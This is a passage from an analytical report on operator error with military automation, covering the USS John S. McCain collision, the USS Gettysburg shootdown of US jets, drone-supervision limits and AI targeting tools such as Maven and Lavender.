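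According to the Navy's report of November 2017, the helmsman had been holding the rudder one to four degrees to the right to keep the ship straight. The transfer centred the rudder, and the ship began to drift left. The captain ordered a lower speed. The ship has two propeller shafts, and the touchscreen throttles moved together only if someone had linked, or "ganged", them. Nobody had, so the lee helmsman slowed only the left shaft. The right one kept driving the ship at 20 knots for another 68 seconds, which pushed the bow further left.

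Control of the steering then moved between stations as sailors tried to get it back. A crew in the after steering compartment, at the stern, took over and briefly turned the rudder to the left. The ships collided at 05:24.

NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* found that the crew had steering control throughout. According to the findings reprinted in PassageMaker, no electrical, mechanical or hydraulic part of the system played a role. As on the Vincennes, the equipment worked, but the crew misunderstood what it was doing. The bridge team believed they had lost steering but did not follow the emergency procedure for it, which included warning nearby ships. The tanker's crew assumed that the destroyer would pass safely ahead.

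#### The missing safeguard

The captain had the system in "backup manual mode", which switched off computer assistance. According to Gizmodo, he told investigators that this was not standard but was common on other destroyers, and that his crew felt "more comfortable" with the more direct link between wheel and rudder. The mode also let one station take the steering without the agreement of the station that had it, which removed a safeguard against accidental transfers of control.

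Captains had chosen the manual mode because they distrusted the automation, but switching the automation off also removed a protection they seem not to have known about. This complicates the usual advice to give people more manual control. The mode was simpler only for the helmsman, and it made it harder for everyone else on the bridge to know who was steering.

Training might have made up for the design. *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, notes that several sailors on watch had come from another warship with "significantly different" steering controls and that nobody had compensated for the difference, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*. The Navy's report identifies the other ship as the cruiser Antietam. It adds that the senior officer responsible for training standards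 on the McCain did not properly understand how to transfer steering between stations, so the people who qualified the helmsmen could not have taught them the step that failed.

#### Crew, Navy or console

The NTSB named the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to poor training and procedures, as the probable cause, and listed the mode among the contributing factors. That formal statement does not mention touchscreens, but a passage of the full report quoted by the news site Task & Purpose says the design of the controls "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision". The lee helmsman could not feel on a touchscreen that the throttles were apart, whereas with a pair of levers he could have seen or felt the mismatch at once.

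The two judgments are compatible. Better training would probably have prevented this collision, since other crews used the same mode without colliding. But the Navy had installed the same error-prone controls on other destroyers, and would have had to train every new helmsman to use them safely.

To prevent accidental transfers, the NTSB recommended that destroyers with this bridge system use the computer-assisted steering modes except in an emergency, Naval Technology reports. It also asked the Navy to follow ASTM F1166, a civilian standard for designing marine equipment around its users. To prevent mismatched throttles, the Navy decided to bring back physical throttles. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw the Navy's ship programmes, announced the change in August 2019 and called the old helm "overly complex". He said that throttles were "the number-one feedback from the fleet", according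 to the Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers*. A survey had found that sailors preferred levers, which is only a preference but is consistent with the NTSB's account of the collision.

The throttles alone would not have prevented the collision, because the crew would still have lost track of the steering. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* put the damage at more than $223 million, over twice the NTSB's minimum figure. The McCain returned to operations in June 2020 after repairs.

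Although a helm is not a weapon, the mistake on the McCain closely resembles the Patriot officer's in 2003. In both cases, a routine order changed more than the person giving it intended, and nobody had checked the system's current state. The McCain collision is the better case to learn from because the evidence is public. An outside agency investigated it with access to the ship's data and published its reasoning, including its criticism of the design. The Vincennes's tapes have gaps, and Central Command released only a summary on the F/A-18 shootdown.

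Operators of uncrewed aircraft had already encountered a similar defect. In April 2006 a US border patrol Predator B crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after the pilot's console locked up and he switched control to the one beside it. The second console had been running the camera. When it changed roles, the lever that had adjusted the camera became the engine's fuel control, and it was in the position that shut the fuel off. The NTSB blamed the pilot for not using the checklist, which required him to match the levers before switching. The finding was fair, but the design had allowed a harmless camera setting to shut off the engine's fuel.

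### Displays that explain themselves

Just as the McCain's crew needed to know which station had control, people who use an identification aid need to know how often it is right. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) tested whether telling them helps. The experiment simulated a device that queries a soldier's transponder before the user fires. The device identifies the soldier as a friend if the transponder replies and shows "unknown" if it doesn't.

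Twenty-four people did the task with and without the aid, whose reliability varied. The researchers told half of them how reliable it was. They measured each person's response bias, meaning how ready the person was to call a target hostile regardless of what it looked like. A sensible user should be readier to do so the more often "unknown" means an enemy. Participants who were told the reliability adjusted their bias more appropriately than those who had to work it out.

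This finding is encouraging, but it concerns how well people's caution matched the aid's reliability, and a better match does not guarantee fewer friendly deaths in a given battle. The researchers could disclose a correct reliability figure because they had created the targets, but in war the figure changes with the mix of targets, so one that is right for one valley may be wrong in the next. A Patriot display showing a reliability figure from tests against missile raids would have misled its crew in the crowded skies of 2003.

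Another approach is to show the software's reasons and let the operator judge them. Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, asked 30 people to direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission the software proposed a preferred plan and an alternative. The display came in three versions:

| Version | What the operator saw |
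|---|---|
| Basic | The two plans |
| With reasoning | The plans, and why the software preferred one |
| With reasoning and forecast | All of the above, with the expected results and how uncertain they were |

Each participant did eight missions with each version. In three of the eight, the software's first choice of plan was wrong because it did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intent. Anyone who always accepted the first choice would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time.

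People made better choices as the display showed more information. They also trusted the software more and found it easier to use, and their workload and response times did not rise. The response times were a surprise, because extra explanation had slowed people down in earlier studies. This result is perhaps the most important one for an air defence crew, because someone with 40 seconds to act cannot use an explanation that takes 20 seconds to read.

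Software that is wrong three times in eight keeps people alert, but most military software would not enter service with that record, and more reliable software invites automation bias. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of reliability with a similar task. The advice was right 65 per cent of the time for some participants and 90 per cent for others. A fuller explanation of the advice made decisions faster and more accurate. It also stopped people from rejecting good advice from the less reliable software, but not from accepting bad advice from the more reliable software.

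That limit is serious because the same kind of error caused the loss of the Tornado. An explanation also helps only people who read it, and officers testing the Navy's prototype display in the 1990s spent little time on its list of evidence. None of these experiments put anyone in danger, and the participants in all of them knew that their task was to judge the advice.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

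Checking advice takes time, and an operator with several vehicles has less of it for each. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, described the limit with a quantity they called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can manage at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting for attention:

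*N* = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

*NT* is neglect time, how long a vehicle can work acceptably without help. *IT* is interaction time, how long the operator needs to deal with a vehicle. *WT* is waiting time. While one vehicle works alone for *NT* minutes, the operator can attend to others, each of which takes *IT* + *WT* minutes. Dividing *NT* by *IT* + *WT* gives the number of other vehicles, and adding 1 includes the original vehicle.

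| Neglect time (min) | Interaction time (min) | Waiting time (min) | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |

If each vehicle can run unattended for five minutes and then needs one minute of interaction, an operator can apparently manage six. Adding one minute of waiting reduces this to 3.5, or three in practice. If the operator must think about each vehicle for three minutes, as might happen before an attack, the limit is two.

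A vehicle may have to wait because the operator is busy with another, needs time to remember what this one was doing or, often, has not noticed that it needs help. In simulations by Cummings and Mitchell, including these delays cut the number of aircraft one operator was predicted to handle by up to 67 per cent, and the failure to notice was the largest cause. Capacity fell by 36 per cent even when the aircraft were automated enough that the operator stepped in only for exceptions.

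The last two rows of the table show why more automation can help less than expected. Doubling the neglect time from five minutes to ten raises the number from 3.5 back to six. But an operator who looks at a vehicle every ten minutes knows less about it than one who looks every five. If noticing and understanding a problem then takes three minutes, the gain disappears. Bainbridge had made the same point about plant operators.

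The formula uses averages, but trouble in war tends to come all at once. If an enemy jams six drones together and each needs a minute of the operator's time, the last waits five minutes. Waiting time also grows with the number of vehicles, so a figure measured with two drones can't be used for ten. The most important omission is how well the operator serves each vehicle. At the limit of six vehicles, the operator in the first row is busy for every minute of a six-minute cycle and has no time to question anything.

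One person seems able to supervise a much larger number of robots by commanding them in groups. Adams and colleagues (2023), in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, estimated the workload of a person who commanded more than 100 ground and air robots in a Pentagon research exercise. The estimate exceeded the overload threshold only about 3 per cent of the time. The commander gave tasks to groups, such as surrounding a building, and the software divided the work among the robots. The interaction time per robot was therefore very small, so the size of the swarm is consistent with the formula for the limit. But the commander could not have known what most of the robots were doing at a given moment. That may be acceptable when they are searching streets, but if they are armed, the commander has to exercise judgment when giving the order to the group, because he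 will not be able to do so for each robot.

### Drone boats and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The US Navy's trials of drone boats in 2025 went wrong before anyone had to supervise a fleet in battle. In August Reuters reported two accidents off California. In the first, a support boat was towing a drone boat made by BlackSea Technologies when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, and rescuers got him out. Weeks later a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix the software, a second drone boat hit its side, jumped over the deck and landed in the water. One of the two boats was made by BlackSea and the other by its rival Saronic.

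Reuters' sources blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and control software from other companies. The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. No public investigation comparable to the one on the McCain exists, so outsiders can't know what the operators' screens showed, or whether a crew thought a boat was idle when it was ready to move. The towed boat's acceleration suggests that somebody was wrong about its state. Standards written for one console and one crew also fit these boats badly, because one company built the hull, another wrote the autonomy software, and the operator had to understand how the two worked together.

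In September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to put the services' scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it will have "service-like authorities", so it can buy equipment as well as direct it. Each service will also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The new command is separate from a regional body of the same name, which U.S. Southern Command announced in April (*Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

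A temporary team, Project Agincourt, has until 1 October 2027 to get the command into an initial working state. Its leaders set the timetable in a 30 November memo. They were to instruct the services on robotics career fields by 4 December, consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of that month, and choose a nominee for commander by 7 January. According to Vincent, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not legislate.

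Career fields are the part of the plan that matters most for operator error. Hegseth wants each service to have specialist jobs and "career paths" for people who work with autonomous systems, and the services have already begun:

| Service | New specialists | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Navy | Robotics warfare rating, created in February 2024 | "Small and selective" at first |
| Army | Tactical drone specialists, trained in Arizona | About 30 soldiers a week in August 2026 |
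| Army Special Forces | Robotics technicians, who help units use new equipment | First ten warrant officers graduated in October 2026 |

These figures come from *Navy introduces new robotics warfare rating* (Correll, 2024), *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* (Nieberg, 2026), and *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators* (Lawrence, 2026). At 30 a week, the Army would train about 1,500 drone specialists a year.

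A separate robotics career could help with the problem that Hawley found in Patriot units, where the Army moved soldiers on before they became proficient. Someone who stays in robotics for ten years will see more of the ways it fails. But a separate career would not standardize the equipment. The sailors from the Antietam were qualified helmsmen, but they were on a bridge whose controls they did not know. A command that both buys drones and shapes their operators' careers could require common control stations, or at least make operators recertify whenever they change equipment.

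In the memo, the leaders of Project Agincourt describe the command's approved mission as building and sustaining cheap uncrewed systems quickly and adapting them in use. Fast adaptation is reasonable when an enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, but each update can change what a button does or when a vehicle acts by itself. The soldiers who tested one new version of the Patriot software in 2006 could not cope with it. Drone crews may face such a change several times a year, and none of the deadlines Vincent lists is for testing whether they can keep up.

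## Training Aegis crews, and USS Gettysburg's attack on US aircraft in 2024

After 2000 the US Navy tried to train smaller crews more cheaply for its Aegis ships, then spent much of the following decade reversing the changes.

### Computer courses and smaller crews

Until 2003, new surface warfare officers spent several months at the Navy's school in Newport before joining a ship. The Navy then dropped the course and sent officers straight to sea with training software on discs, to work through in their spare time. Enlisted technicians also did more of their training at a computer and less with an instructor and real equipment. The Navy made the crews of its cruisers and destroyers smaller in the same years, under a policy called "optimal manning".

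Computer courses and smaller crews were both meant to save money, but the courses left sailors with more to learn on board, and the smaller crews had fewer experienced people to teach them.

In February 2010 a review panel led by retired vice admiral Phillip Balisle concluded that shorter schooling, smaller crews and tight maintenance budgets had worn down the surface fleet. The panel was especially worried about the Aegis radars. Their technicians lacked training, spare parts and often an experienced supervisor, and crews had begun to accept a degraded radar as normal. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found the same year that the Navy had no good measure of how computer courses affected sailors' work.

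Classroom teaching for new officers returned in 2012 with an eight-week course. The more important changes for air defence came later. In 2015 the Navy set up what is now the Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center, which trains "warfare tactics instructors", officers who study one kind of warfare for months and then teach it to crews. New simulators ashore in San Diego and Norfolk reproduce an Aegis combat information center, so a whole team can practise against a raid. Ships also began doing an advanced exercise at sea, usually for two to three weeks, in which the instructors come aboard and review the ship's recordings with the crew after each event.

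This was close to what Bainbridge had recommended for people who supervise automatic equipment, and the reviews resemble the self-correction training of the 1990s. But the Navy did not fix its crew shortage. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office reported that ships lacked about 15 per cent of the crew they needed, and in December 2025 a senior Navy official acknowledged 18,000 unfilled posts at sea, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). Training one ship's team in a simulator is also a poor substitute for time at sea with the carrier and aircraft the ship has to protect.

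### A cruiser that rarely sailed with its carrier

USS Gettysburg had very little of that time. American Homefront Project's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile* (2025) reported that the cruiser was the first ship to emerge from a controversial, years-long modernisation programme. In September 2024 it deployed with the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman as the group's air-defence commander, so its crew was responsible for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones for every ship in the group.

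The Navy had planned ten days of joint sailing for the group but cut this to two because it was short of refuelling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). A member of the group's staff told investigators that they never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else. The Gettysburg and the carrier spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart during the deployment. The Gettysburg was with the group for seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and it rejoined the carrier in the Red Sea only on 18 December.

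Gettysburg's equipment was also failing. Link 16, the radio network on which ships and aircraft share tracks and report their own positions, dropped out repeatedly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation on several intermittent faults in the IFF. Old replies stayed on the screen, and replies in Mode 5, the encrypted military mode that succeeded Mode 4, did not appear. Other replies did not match the tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that combines radar measurements from several ships. The strike group did almost nothing about the IFF faults, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

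A fault like this matters most when the crew do not know about it, because it changes what a missing reply means. Suppose that there are ten friendly jets in the area for every missile, and that missiles never reply to IFF. If 1 per cent of friendly jets also fail to reply, the probability that a silent track is a missile is

1 / (1 + 10 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91.

If a fault raises the share of silent jets to 20 per cent, the probability becomes

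1 / (1 + 10 × 0.20) ≈ 0.33.

The figures are invented, but they show how a crew that believes its IFF works could be 91 per cent sure that a track is a missile when it is twice as likely to be a friendly jet.

### The night of 21 December

That evening, the Truman's aircraft attacked targets in Yemen belonging to the Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran that had been firing on ships in the Red Sea for more than a year. The Gettysburg's crew had not helped plan the strike. Several members of its combat information center team did not know when the aircraft would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond.

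Link 16 went down for about three hours after the launch. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the group. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him and that he had called his superiors to say he was concerned.

Several things then went wrong together as the jets came back to land:

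- A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had to reduce the coverage of its main radar until shortly before the engagement.
- The airborne radar aircraft overhead, an E-2D Hawkeye, had a radar fault of its own.
- A new watch took over in the combat information center. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know that the IFF was faulty.
- Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

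Two F/A-18s were still in the air. The cruiser's screens showed them as "unknown", and the team took them for cruise missiles. A jet landing on a carrier descends towards the most valuable ship in the group, much as an attacking missile would. The RAF Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down in 2003 had also been descending to land. The Navy has not said how much the flight path contributed to the Gettysburg team's mistake.

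At 02:25 local time on 22 December (23:25 GMT on 21 December), the cruiser fired at the first jet, which was serving as a tanker. Its crew of two saw the missile rise and assumed it was aimed at a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected, and both survived. About a minute later the cruiser fired at the second jet, which had just taken fuel from the first. The pilot accelerated, and the missile's motor burned out before it passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. The Gettysburg targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

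Staff on the carrier had begun to realise what was happening. The group's legal officer saw friendly tracks where the system had earlier identified a missile, and then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The battle watch captain, who was on duty for the admiral, took almost five minutes to give an order to hold fire. An order in the first minute might have saved the second crew from a missile, but after that it could only have protected the third aircraft.

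The admiral's staff could overrule the cruiser's shots but did not have to approve them. Their position was much like that of an operator "on the loop" with an automatic weapon, who must recognise a mistake and intervene within seconds. Investigators found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

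### What the investigators concluded

The Navy published the investigation, with heavy deletions, in December 2025. Investigators put most of the blame on the captain and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". He had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him regain his understanding of it. The investigators thought he had enough information to see that the jets were friendly, but acknowledged that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had limited him.

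The investigators also criticised his crew and the group's staff. People on watch across the group had enough information and time to prevent the attack but did not use "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up about a mistake and persisting until somebody responds. The crew also trusted the ship's technology too much. They assumed Link 16 and the IFF were working, so they took the absence of a friendly signal as a sign of an enemy. Investigators thought fatigue might have contributed.

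The Navy's short public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes: too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser, and poor cohesion in the group. It omits the equipment, including the broken IFF. Critics of the Vincennes inquiry complained in 1988 that the Navy blamed its people to protect its machines, and the same complaint could be made about this summary. Officials were more candid with reporters, and one told TWZ that the problem connecting IFF with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" and had turned up across the fleet.

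Strong evidence supports both kinds of cause. The investigators held that the captain could have known about the faulty equipment and the crew's weak skills and made allowances for them. That is a fair standard for a captain, but it is harder to apply to the operators, who started their watch without knowing about the fault.

Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved Hodges in January 2025, while The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour. The Navy says it has held people accountable but will not say whom or how.

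#### Claims from outside the investigation

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, published a more detailed account months before the investigation came out, in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He drew on unnamed people with knowledge of parts of the event. By his account, three people had good evidence that the jet was friendly:

- An operator on the Gettysburg received a correct Mode 5 reply from it. The crew then reduced the radar's coverage for the helicopter, and when the radar found the jet again, somebody labelled it a missile.
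- Another operator recognised the jet from its radar signals. He apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer.
- A woman on the carrier announced over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but she did not persist.

Eyer also writes that CEC was out of action, and that the Navy had delivered the ship's software with faults it had not told the crew about. These faults delayed Mode 5 replies, electronic warfare reports and the position reports that aircraft send over Link 16.

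The official findings support the general picture. Investigators documented faults with Mode 5, CEC and the Link 16 position reports, and found that people with useful information had not raised it forcefully. They have not publicly confirmed the three individual stories. Eyer's claim that the Navy certified the ship after it performed in training at a level that would once have been failing is also unconfirmed, although the investigators did call its watchstanders' proficiency deficient.

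If the story about the button is true, the operator acted as the system's designers intended, but his action failed because of a software fault. Training sailors to repeat important reports aloud would help, but it would add traffic to the voice circuits, which had already broken down under heavy use on the Vincennes.

### Gettysburg and Vincennes

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
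| Expectation | An Iranian air attack around 4 July | More Houthi missiles, and no friendly aircraft left in the air |
| Display | Large screens without altitude; label "assumed enemy" | Friendly jets shown as "unknown" |
| Identity data | A correct civil reply, and a military one that an operator wrongly linked to the airliner | Friendly replies missing or unreliable because of faults |
| Challenge from others | An officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial | Too weak to stop the shots, according to investigators |
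| Time | 3 minutes 40 seconds for the captain | No published figure; enough to prevent the attack, according to investigators |

The Gettysburg crew trusted a system that had failed to recognise their own jets, whereas the Vincennes crew misread a system that had recorded the airliner correctly. The Gettysburg error was closer to that of the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado after they too treated a missing IFF reply as evidence of an enemy.

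The Gettysburg's crew needed to know which parts of Aegis were working that night, as well as which were usually reliable. The IFF faults were intermittent and the new watch had not heard about them, so even operators who knew Aegis well could be wrong about the picture in front of them.

Gettysburg had much better equipment than Vincennes. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, written soon after the event, pointed to its more advanced sensors and its links to other ships and aircraft, and found the shootdown even more puzzling because a tanker flies slowly and predictably. Those links were supposed to supply the independent evidence that Rogers lacked in 1988. But Link 16, IFF and the Hawkeye's radar were all unreliable by the time the jets came in to land, so a friendly aircraft's absence from all three did not amount to three independent signs that it was hostile.

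Teamwork training like that of the 1990s, a remedy from earlier accidents, was in place but failed. Investigators wrote that the Navy had "expected, trained on, and certified" forceful backup, so the crew had the skill at least formally. The simulator experiments had never tested whether people would contradict a captain at two in the morning, during a real attack, when many of them had just come on watch.

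Another remedy from 1988, having a senior officer check important reports, also existed in some form, because the admiral's staff could overrule the cruiser. It failed because nobody with that authority used it in time. There seems to have been no reliable warning that IFF was degraded, either as an alarm on the display or as an item in the handover between watches. Of the missing safeguards, this would probably have been the easiest to add.

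The altitude displays that investigators wanted after the Vincennes shootdown are less relevant to the Gettysburg case, because nothing released about it suggests that the crew misread a figure.

### Hessen, and the war with Iran

In February 2024, ten months before the Gettysburg fired on US jets, the crew of the German frigate Hessen made a similar mistake in the same waters, firing two missiles at a US MQ-9 Reaper drone. A malfunction in the ship's radar system kept the missiles from reaching the drone, according to Business Insider. German officials said at the time that the crew could not identify the drone and that none of the allies they asked had claimed it.

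If so, the Hessen's crew sought a second opinion, unlike the Tor operator near Tehran, who fired before he got an answer. But the answer depended on what the allies knew about their own drones. The Reaper had nobody aboard to notice the missiles and escape, and a fault in the ship's equipment saved the drone. Germany has published far less about this case than the US Navy has about the Gettysburg, so it is not possible to say what the operators' screens showed.

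Two more cases come from the US war with Iran in 2026. On the morning of 2 March, local time, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait while Iran was attacking with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) and said that Kuwait had acknowledged it.

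The statement did not specify the weapon, though "air defences" suggests missile batteries on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who said that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. The US command declined to comment. If the report is right, the incident was a fighter pilot's error rather than one by a Patriot crew supervising an automated battery.

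The second case occurred this month, when a US F-16 was lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Its pilot ejected safely. US officials first suspected an Iranian surface-to-air missile, but two days later the command preliminarily blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Lee, 2026, *US Says F-16 Fighter Downed Near Strait of Hormuz*). Iran's military had already denied responsibility and blamed another F-16. The full investigation continues, and officials have not established which type of aircraft fired or what role, if any, automation played.

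The first explanation, a supposed Iranian shootdown, added to the pressure on President Trump to retaliate. A Pentagon spokesman also announced that the department would replace the phrase "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", which does not indicate whether the victims were on the same side. Anyone who compiles a record of these incidents will therefore need to check the details of each one.

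### How often do crews make this mistake?

Despite these failures, crews also defended their ships successfully many times. Investigators counted more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack US Navy forces between October 2023 and the shootdown, and none hit a US warship. In January 2024 a cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before its Phalanx gun destroyed it, which shows how little time a crew had to wait before firing. More than 30 US warships took part in the fighting. The tactics instructors studied recordings of the engagements and sent advice to the fleet, and it is reasonable to think that the rebuilt training contributed to these successful defences.

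Dividing one mistaken attack by 200 to get an error rate of half a per cent has two problems, even if every attempted attack led to exactly one decision to fire.

One event is too few to estimate the rate of mistakes precisely. The standard 95 per cent confidence interval for a single observed event runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 expected events. Over 200 engagements, that is a rate between about one mistake in 8,000 engagements and one in 36. Counting the Gettysburg's two shots as two mistakes would narrow the range, but they are not independent, because the same team fired both within about a minute and under the same false belief.

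The choice of denominator is also arbitrary. The Navy said in January 2025 that its ships had fired about 120 missiles of the type the Gettysburg used. Two missiles fired at friendly jets are about 1.7 per cent of that number. A pilot would care more about mistaken attacks per flight near an Aegis ship, but the Navy has not published the number of flights. That rate must be much lower, since the great majority of flights ended without incident.

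The count of mistakes may be incomplete too. The command's first announcement mentioned only the jet that was hit. The official account of the second missile and the third targeted aircraft came almost a year later, in an investigation that the Navy would probably not have held if both missiles had missed. Crews who nearly fired on a friendly aircraft but stopped in time have little reason to publicise it. The Red Sea record is strong evidence that Aegis crews can defend ships against missiles and drones, but it can't show how safe friendly aircraft are around them.

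### Corrective actions

Navy officials described several changes when they released the investigation in December 2025:

| Action | Problem addressed | Status given in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct faults in Aegis software, including its handling of IFF | Friendly jets that appeared as "unknown" | More than $55 million invested; work continuing |
| 15 initiatives in combat training, led by the tactics instructors' center | Weak skills and teamwork | Implemented, according to officials |
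| Office of Warfighting Advantage | Lessons from accidents that never reach the training | Established |
| Send the report to dozens of units | Other crews repeating the mistake | Recommended by the rear admiral who oversaw the investigation |

The software work is most clearly connected to the cause, and the problem affected more than one ship. But the amount spent does not show whether Mode 5 replies now appear reliably on the screen. The Navy could show that by flying its own jets past each updated ship and publishing the share that the crew identified correctly. The 15 training initiatives are even harder to judge, because officials said how many there were but did not describe each one.

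None of these actions guarantees a cruiser more time with its carrier. The joint sailing before the deployment shrank to two days because the Navy lacked refuelling ships, and a new training office cannot fix that shortage. Breaking Defense reported that the senior official who briefed reporters argued that fleet commanders do not certify a unit to deploy unless it has the people, training and equipment for its mission, but the Gettysburg had passed that certification. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, admitted that he had failed to assess the total risk in the group, including its proficiency and the state of its equipment.

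## Software that recommends targets and the people who approve them, 2017 to 2026

The Gettysburg's crew had to judge fast-moving tracks that they thought were about to hit their ship. Many targets on land do not move, and the officer who approves an attack on a depot or a headquarters may have hours to decide. Since 2017 armed forces have increasingly used software to find such targets in images, intercepted signals and databases.

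Software that recommends targets has changed the operator's task. Analysts used to search for a target and build the case for attacking it, so they knew how strong the case was. Now they often receive a finished proposal and have to find any errors in it. The evidence can also be years old, so a proposal may be wrong even when every sensor is working.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because analysts could not keep up with its drone video. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that analysts typically spent 16-hour days watching it. Maven's engineers built image-recognition models to search the video and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared. The models helped little while analysts were still moving between eight unconnected screens and a set of PowerPoint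 slides, so the engineers brought the work together in one program, the Maven Smart System, supplied by the American company Palantir.

Commands arrange the work differently, but a target broadly goes through these steps:

1. Models search satellite images and drone video for objects such as vehicles and launchers. The results appear on a map, together with signals intelligence and existing records.
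2. An analyst examines a result and either discards it or nominates it as a target.
3. The program suggests units and weapons that could attack it.
4. A commander approves or refuses the attack, usually after a lawyer has advised on it.

A fixed site, such as a barracks, may reach the second step from a database that people compiled years earlier, without any new detection.

By May 2026 Maven had more than 50,000 users. Stanley credited it and a related data platform with enabling US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran. That averages about 170 targets a day over the 75 days between the first strikes and his testimony, but the real pace was faster because he said it took "just weeks". He described the time saved as both "days into seconds" and "weeks to hours". These may refer to different parts of the process, but he did not define either, and neither shows how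 long a person spent checking a target.

Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Bloomberg, 2024) reports one US targeting officer's estimate that an officer could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That reduces the time for each target from two minutes to 45 seconds. The article also reports that soldiers identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, or under 30 per cent in snow. The models have probably improved a good deal since then.

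How the higher pace affects mistakes depends on what the officer no longer has time to notice. In an example with invented rates, one proposal in 20 is wrong, an officer with two minutes per proposal catches half of the wrong ones, and an officer with 45 seconds catches a fifth. The slower officer sees 30 proposals an hour, of which 1.5 are wrong, and approves 0.75 of the wrong ones. The faster officer sees 80, of which four are wrong, and approves 3.2 of those. Wrong approvals more than quadruple, while total approvals less than triple. A program that proposed fewer wrong targets could cancel this effect.

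There is little public evidence on which effect is stronger. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early US use of AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after its introduction, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. This is a reason to question claims that AI makes strikes more precise, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase, because the US also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

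### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's military used two recommendation systems in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender concerns people. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, which was based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

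| | Gospel | Lavender, according to Abraham's sources |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Intelligence on places and their use | Data on phones, contacts and movements |
| Output | A building or other structure to attack | A score from 1 to 100 for how likely a person was to be a militant |
| Human check | An analyst reviews the proposal | About 20 seconds, often just to confirm that the target was a man |
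| Volume | 100 targets a day, against 50 a year before | Up to 37,000 people on the list |
| Errors | No published figure | About 10 per cent, from a sample the military checked |

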